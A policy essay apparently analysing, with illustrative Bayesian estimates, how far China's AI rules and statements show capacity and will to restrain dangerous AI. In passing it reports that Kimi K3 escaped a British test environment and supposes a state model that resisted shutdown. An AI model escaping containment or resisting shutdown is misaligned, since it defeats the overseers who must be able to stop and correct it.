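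Moonshot must have decided to filter the training data before the export controls were proposed on 16 October, because it announced the trained model only a week later. It may have heard that the controls were coming, and they would ban exports of AI that generates malware. It also had its own reasons to look responsible. Kimi K3 had escaped from a British test environment in August, the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong.

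The weights of K3.1 Pro went online on 4 November, 19 days after Beijing proposed restricting models at a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. The controls were still a draft, and officials may have looked at the model privately and found it acceptable, but Beijing let the company release a model that solved four out of five hacking tasks.

Local officials were more enthusiastic than cautious about the Kimi series. When Kimi K3 came out in July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* praised its efficiency and looked forward to the release of its weights.

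Moonshot's decision counts as capability restraint, and it shows that a Chinese company can practice it with little loss of general performance. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test despite the missing data. But Moonshot restrained only the published version. It also trained the more dangerous one, if only for comparison, and no Chinese rule limits what the company does with it.

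### How China answered the call to slow down

Beijing's official reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hinder good global governance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times).

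The experts in that article assumed the Americans were insincere. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that companies struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he added. Americans who oppose a slowdown often say that China wouldn't slow down either.

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the official statements and found that most of the attacks concerned what Amodei had written about China, and few dealt with the idea of slowing down. They think the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it responds to a policy proposal.

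The events of the summer support this. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond and no major debate followed. Beijing objected only when a slowdown was paired with measures to contain China. It may have ignored the earlier statements because it didn't take them seriously, so its silence doesn't show that it was interested.

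Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were skeptical of Amodei's plan but did not reject it outright. Some doubted his motives, and others doubted that the plan would work. In private conversations, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang compare this to the mixed reaction in the United States, and they say that the Chinese community as a whole has not embraced the idea.

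Even the state press leaves some room for cooperation. In another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts say that winning the race would not protect anyone from the shared risks of AI. That premise would support a mutual slowdown, though the experts used it to criticize Washington.

These findings count against the claim that China has already ruled out restraint, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept it. People who talk to foreign researchers are likely to be more open to foreign ideas than the officials who decide. Public opinion is also unlikely to pressure those officials. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to state control rather than public consent, so Chinese people who want AI to slow down have little chance to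 organize or say so.

### The Qiushi essay and the talk of guardrails

In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI that went further than the state press had in September. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

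Party journals don't print essays like this carelessly, so its subject is evidently acceptable to senior officials. But some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change in policy. The essay also does not call for slowing AI progress.

Chinese companies haven't behaved as if a slowdown were coming. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Such research could lead to the explosion *Qiushi* described. If the leadership meant to accept slower progress in exchange for control, this research would be a natural place to start, but there is no public sign that officials have told either company to stop.

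Four days after the essay appeared, and a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little, jacquesthibs notes. Wang notes that the two governments had already agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails when Trump visited China in May. Six months later, they had repeated the promise but still had not said what the guardrails would forbid.

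## How much should the rules change an outsider's estimate?

The rules should noticeably raise an outsider's estimate of China's capacity to restrain AI developers, but hardly change the estimate of its will to do so. China reviewed more than a thousand AI services before launch, and a weak state would often have failed at that. But almost any Chinese government would have censored chatbots, whether or not it was willing to hold back a dangerous model.

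### When an action is evidence of an intention

An action is evidence of an intention if someone who has the intention is more likely to take it than someone who doesn't. Suppose the law requires every restaurant to keep a fire extinguisher. Careful and careless owners both have one, so a customer who sees it learns almost nothing about the owner. The customer learns much more if the owner closes the kitchen on a Saturday night because of a faint smell of gas, since a careless owner would rarely give up a night's sales.

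China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement about the risks of frontier AI, is weak evidence that Chinese officials took those risks seriously. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Chinese officials also worried about being shut out of international AI governance, so they had a good reason to sign even if frontier AI didn't frighten them.

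When others know a government might be lying, it can still convince them of its intentions with what political scientists call a costly signal, an action that a government without those intentions would usually find too burdensome. James Fearon described two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders can sink costs by bearing them up front, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking.

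*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. A state commits to paying the first kind over time, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. It pays the second kind at once but can recover it by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a commitment more credible when the cost was high, but only the recoverable kind did so when the cost was low.

In a 2023 brief for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI. Their examples of sunk costs include "licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms", which seems to describe China's system. But they define a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. The Interim Measures contain no promise to hold back a powerful model, so Beijing could train a dangerous model without breaking any commitment in them. Chinese companies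 also bear much of the cost of registration, which affects the leadership only indirectly.

The rules also do little to constrain the leadership. Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the rules change what companies build, so he rejects the conclusion, common abroad, that they are meaningless because the Party can disregard them whenever it likes. But because the Party can rewrite the rules, they are still a poor guarantee of what it will do later.

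### Are domestic rules signals to foreigners?

The Interim Measures are probably not a signal in Fearon's sense, because Beijing wrote them for Chinese companies and not to persuade another state. Outsiders can still learn from them. The CSET brief notes that "not all signals are intentional", and an unintentional signal like this one is easier to trust because Beijing had little reason to fake its content rules to impress Washington.

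A sincere action can still have a motive unrelated to dangerous AI. Sheehan traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their personalized feeds weakened its control over what the public discussed.

China's climate policy shows the kind of behavior that would be more informative. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers genuinely believe in climate change and did not adopt clean energy only to import less oil and gas. Chan's best evidence is China's effort to move away from coal. China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about energy security would keep burning it. Dirty air gave Beijing another reason to burn less, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but Chan is right to look for behavior that the more obvious motive can't explain.

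Censorship explains most of what the Interim Measures require, but it would not explain a ban on publishing a model that satisfies the censors and is very good at breaking into power grids.

### The arithmetic for will

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, can express this comparison in numbers. The probabilities below are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own.

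Suppose an outsider who has not heard of the rules thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leadership would restrain dangerous capabilities. Out of 1,000 possible Chinese governments, 300 would then be willing to do so and 700 would not. If 95% of the willing governments and 90% of the unwilling ones would adopt content rules for AI, then 285 willing and 630 unwilling governments would have such rules, or 915 in total. About 31% of those 915 are willing, so learning that China has the rules should raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 31%.

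In general, if *p* is the starting estimate, *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence from a willing government and *b* is the chance of seeing it from an unwilling one, then:

new estimate = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The estimate barely changes because *a* and *b* are close. The 90% for unwilling governments is reasonable because, as an article in Lawfare notes, China has regulated films, television, games and publications for decades. It would have been strange for officials not to regulate a new product that writes about politics for millions of people. With 80% instead, the estimate would still rise only to 34%.

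Starting from a different estimate doesn't make the update much larger either. An outsider might think there is a 10% chance that China would restrain itself alone and a 40% chance that it would under an agreement. With the original likelihoods, the rules raise these to about 10.5% and 41%. People who disagree strongly about China's will must therefore be relying mostly on something other than the content rules.

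After the first one or two content rules, an outsider learns almost nothing new from the rest about China's will to restrain dangerous AI capabilities. A government that already censors news feeds was always likely to censor chatbots, and one that censors chatbots was likely to regulate AI companions. Treating six regulations as if each had the same effect as the first would raise the estimate from 30% to 37%, which would overstate the evidence.

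### Why the same rules say more about capacity

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China could restrain its AI developers. A state that could restrain them might have an 80% chance of setting up a review like China's and keeping it going, compared with 30% for a state that couldn't. Out of 1,000 possible states, half of them capable, 400 capable and 150 incapable ones would have such a review, so the outsider's estimate rises to 400 out of 550, or about 73%.

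The rules are stronger evidence that China could restrain dangerous AI capabilities than that it would. A state that couldn't regulate AI effectively could still publish a strict rule, but companies might ignore it, or officials might never get through the applications. A government unwilling to restrain dangerous capabilities could still adopt and enforce content rules, because it wants them for other reasons.

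Sheehan argues that China's series of narrow regulations has built up bureaucratic know-how, and that officials can reuse tools such as the algorithm registry for each new rule. The Lawfare article adds that the generative AI rules, unlike older licensing systems, cover production inputs. Officials have therefore had some practice at regulating how companies build a model, which they would need for any limit on capabilities.

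The 73% figure applies best to stopping the public release of a known model, because officials practice doing that. They get much less practice at finding secret training runs. Suppose a state that could find one had a 70% chance of running such a review, and a state that couldn't had a 60% chance. Seeing the review would then raise the estimated probability that China could find a secret run only from 50% to 54%.

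Restraint requires both capacity and will. If the two were independent, the outsider's estimate of the chance that China has both would rise from 15% to about 23%, almost entirely because of the evidence about capacity. Even proof that China could stop any developer it chose would leave that estimate at 31%, because the outsider would still doubt that it wanted to.

### What stronger evidence would do

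Suppose Chinese regulators publicly refuse to let a company release a model because it is too good at hacking. A willing government might have a 30% chance of doing this in a given year, and an unwilling one a 3% chance. The refusal would raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the government is willing from 31% to about 82%.

Refusing the model is much stronger evidence of willingness than adopting content rules, even though a willing government is less likely to do it (30% versus 95%). A willing government is ten times as likely as an unwilling one to refuse the model, but only about 1.06 times as likely to adopt content rules.

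The table gives illustrative figures for other evidence. Each row starts again from 31%.

| Evidence | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | New estimate of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on exporting powerful models | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Party leaders call for oversight of AI safety | 70% | 50% | 39% |
| A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities | 50% | 15% | 60% |
| A model publicly refused for its hacking ability | 30% | 3% | 82% |

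Export limits should change an outsider's estimate only slightly, because they also protect Chinese technology, so a government that wanted to win an AI race would impose them too.

Party leaders called for oversight of AI safety in a major policy document in July 2024. Sheehan notes that they listed this oversight after food safety and biosecurity and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so censorship doesn't explain the call. But making the call required no sacrifice from them, so the table gives it only a modest effect.

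Compulsory tests would be better evidence because they could force officials to act on a bad result. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that regulators might require developers to use the evaluations that state-backed laboratories were already producing. He thought a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger signal. The association that China launched six months later can't require a company to hand over a model, so it is weaker evidence than such an institute would be.

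Even a public refusal could have more than one explanation. Beijing might keep a hacking model off the market to protect Chinese banks but still give it to the security services, in which case the state would give up little. If that made a government unwilling to restrain dangerous capabilities 10% likely to refuse the model instead of 3%, the outsider's estimate would reach only 58%. An outsider would therefore need to know who was still allowed to use the model.

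By the same reasoning, an outsider who would raise their estimate after a public refusal should lower it a little after each year without one. If a willing government has a 30% chance of publicly refusing a model in a given year and an unwilling one has a 3% chance, a year with no refusal should lower the estimate from 31% to about 25%.

So far the drop should be smaller than that, because the CAC doesn't publish its refusals and until recently few Chinese models were dangerous enough to refuse. With chances of 10% and 1%, the estimate falls only to 29%. The lack of known refusals will be stronger evidence as Chinese models improve, especially those with open weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. If Beijing keeps letting companies publish increasingly capable models, its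 inaction will become real evidence that it is unwilling to restrain dangerous capabilities.

### A party that tolerates no rivals

Defenders of the argument from regulation can reply that the Party censors because it will not tolerate a rival source of power, and that an AI nobody could control would be the most powerful rival it had ever faced. By this reasoning, the fear that led the Party to write the content rules should also lead it to restrain dangerous AI.

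Elon Musk's 2023 warning to Chinese officials appealed to the same fear. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how little competition the Party accepts. Personal freedoms grew enormously along with the private economy, but the authorities have consistently refused to allow independent organizing. Since the Party breaks up small independent groups, it would probably not welcome a machine it couldn't control.

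If this is right, governments that lack the fear are less likely both to censor AI strictly and to restrain it. The outsider should then lower the probability that an unwilling government would impose strict content rules. If that probability is 60% instead of 90%, the estimated chance that China is willing to restrain AI rises from 30% to 40%.

However, the Party's intolerance of rivals was well known long before 2023. An outsider who finds the argument convincing should have started with an estimate above 30%, and learning about the Interim Measures should then raise it only a little. The argument is a reason to think China is more willing in general, but the rules are only a small part of the evidence for it.

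The argument also requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI could become a rival. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect human-level AI but not superintelligence, and the leadership may be more skeptical than the companies. Musk thought his warning had worked, but Edgerton reported that Representative Mike Gallagher, who was in the same online discussion, was less sure. Musk also acknowledged having "some vested interests in China".

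### The same fear could favor building it

The Party's fear of losing power could also push it to build very powerful AI. If a superintelligence could overthrow a government, the Party might see one owned by the United States as the more immediate threat and want its own.

In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that fits this reading. His first concern was that AI threatened China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction.

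Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that he did not propose slowing down. SCSP, an American group concerned with technological competition, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the Chinese mainly debate control versus speed. Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, and SCSP asks, "whose control?" Xi could mean that people must always be able to stop the machine, or that the Party must give the orders.

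China's history gives its leaders another reason to want powerful AI. Bequelin writes that they have treated science and technology as the main driver of development since Deng Xiaoping took power in 1978, and that they associate it with rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. They could therefore see giving up powerful AI as riskier than developing it.

Leaders who are confident that they could shut down a dangerous AI also have less reason to stop a risky project in advance. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and hauling in those responsible. If Beijing believes this would work, its capacity and will to restrain AI are not independent, and evidence that it is good at stopping things could slightly lower the estimated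 chance that it would hold back early.

On this view, the governments most eager for control are the most likely to write content rules and the least likely to forgo powerful AI. The outsider might then expect content rules from 95% of governments unwilling to restrain dangerous AI and 85% of willing ones. In that case, the rules would lower the outsider's estimate that China is willing from 30% to about 28%.

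| How the Party's desire for control affects AI policy | Rules if willing | Rules if unwilling | Estimate of will, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leads to censorship and has little effect on restraint | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| It also makes the Party restrain AI it can't control | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| It makes the Party build powerful AI under its own command | 85% | 95% | 28% |

Both accounts of the motive could be partly true. A party that wants to command AI has reason to stop a model it thinks it can't control and to build one it thinks it can. Its policy then depends on how much its leaders trust their engineers, and outsiders can't learn that from a rule about what chatbots may say. The 31% estimate is therefore a reasonable middle position.

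How Beijing treats its own projects would be better evidence. If it stopped a private company's model while the Ministry of State Security built a similar one, that would be consistent with a desire for control. Halting a state project because the model had resisted shutdown would be strong evidence that Beijing feared the model itself.

### How long an estimate stays good

Even an accurate estimate of China's willingness to restrain dangerous AI could go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems they identify also apply to China.

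They call the first the power shift problem. A state's behavior today may not show what it would do after AI made it much stronger. Beijing might accept limits while it is behind and abandon them once it has a chance to lead.

The second is the type shift problem. A state's intentions can change because new people take charge or the same people come to want something different. Suppose an outsider is 82% sure that Beijing is willing to restrain dangerous AI after seeing it refuse a dangerous model. If a willing government has a one in four chance of changing its mind before the decision that matters, the estimate for that later date falls to about 61%, ignoring the chance that an unwilling government becomes willing.

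An agreement with inspections would make outsiders less dependent on such guesses, because they could check for violations themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments start by telling each other where their major AI data centers are and what their unreleased models can do. These disclosures would lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification and help each side see whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. According to SCSP, the White House said in September that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help after an accident, but it would not show either side what the other was training.
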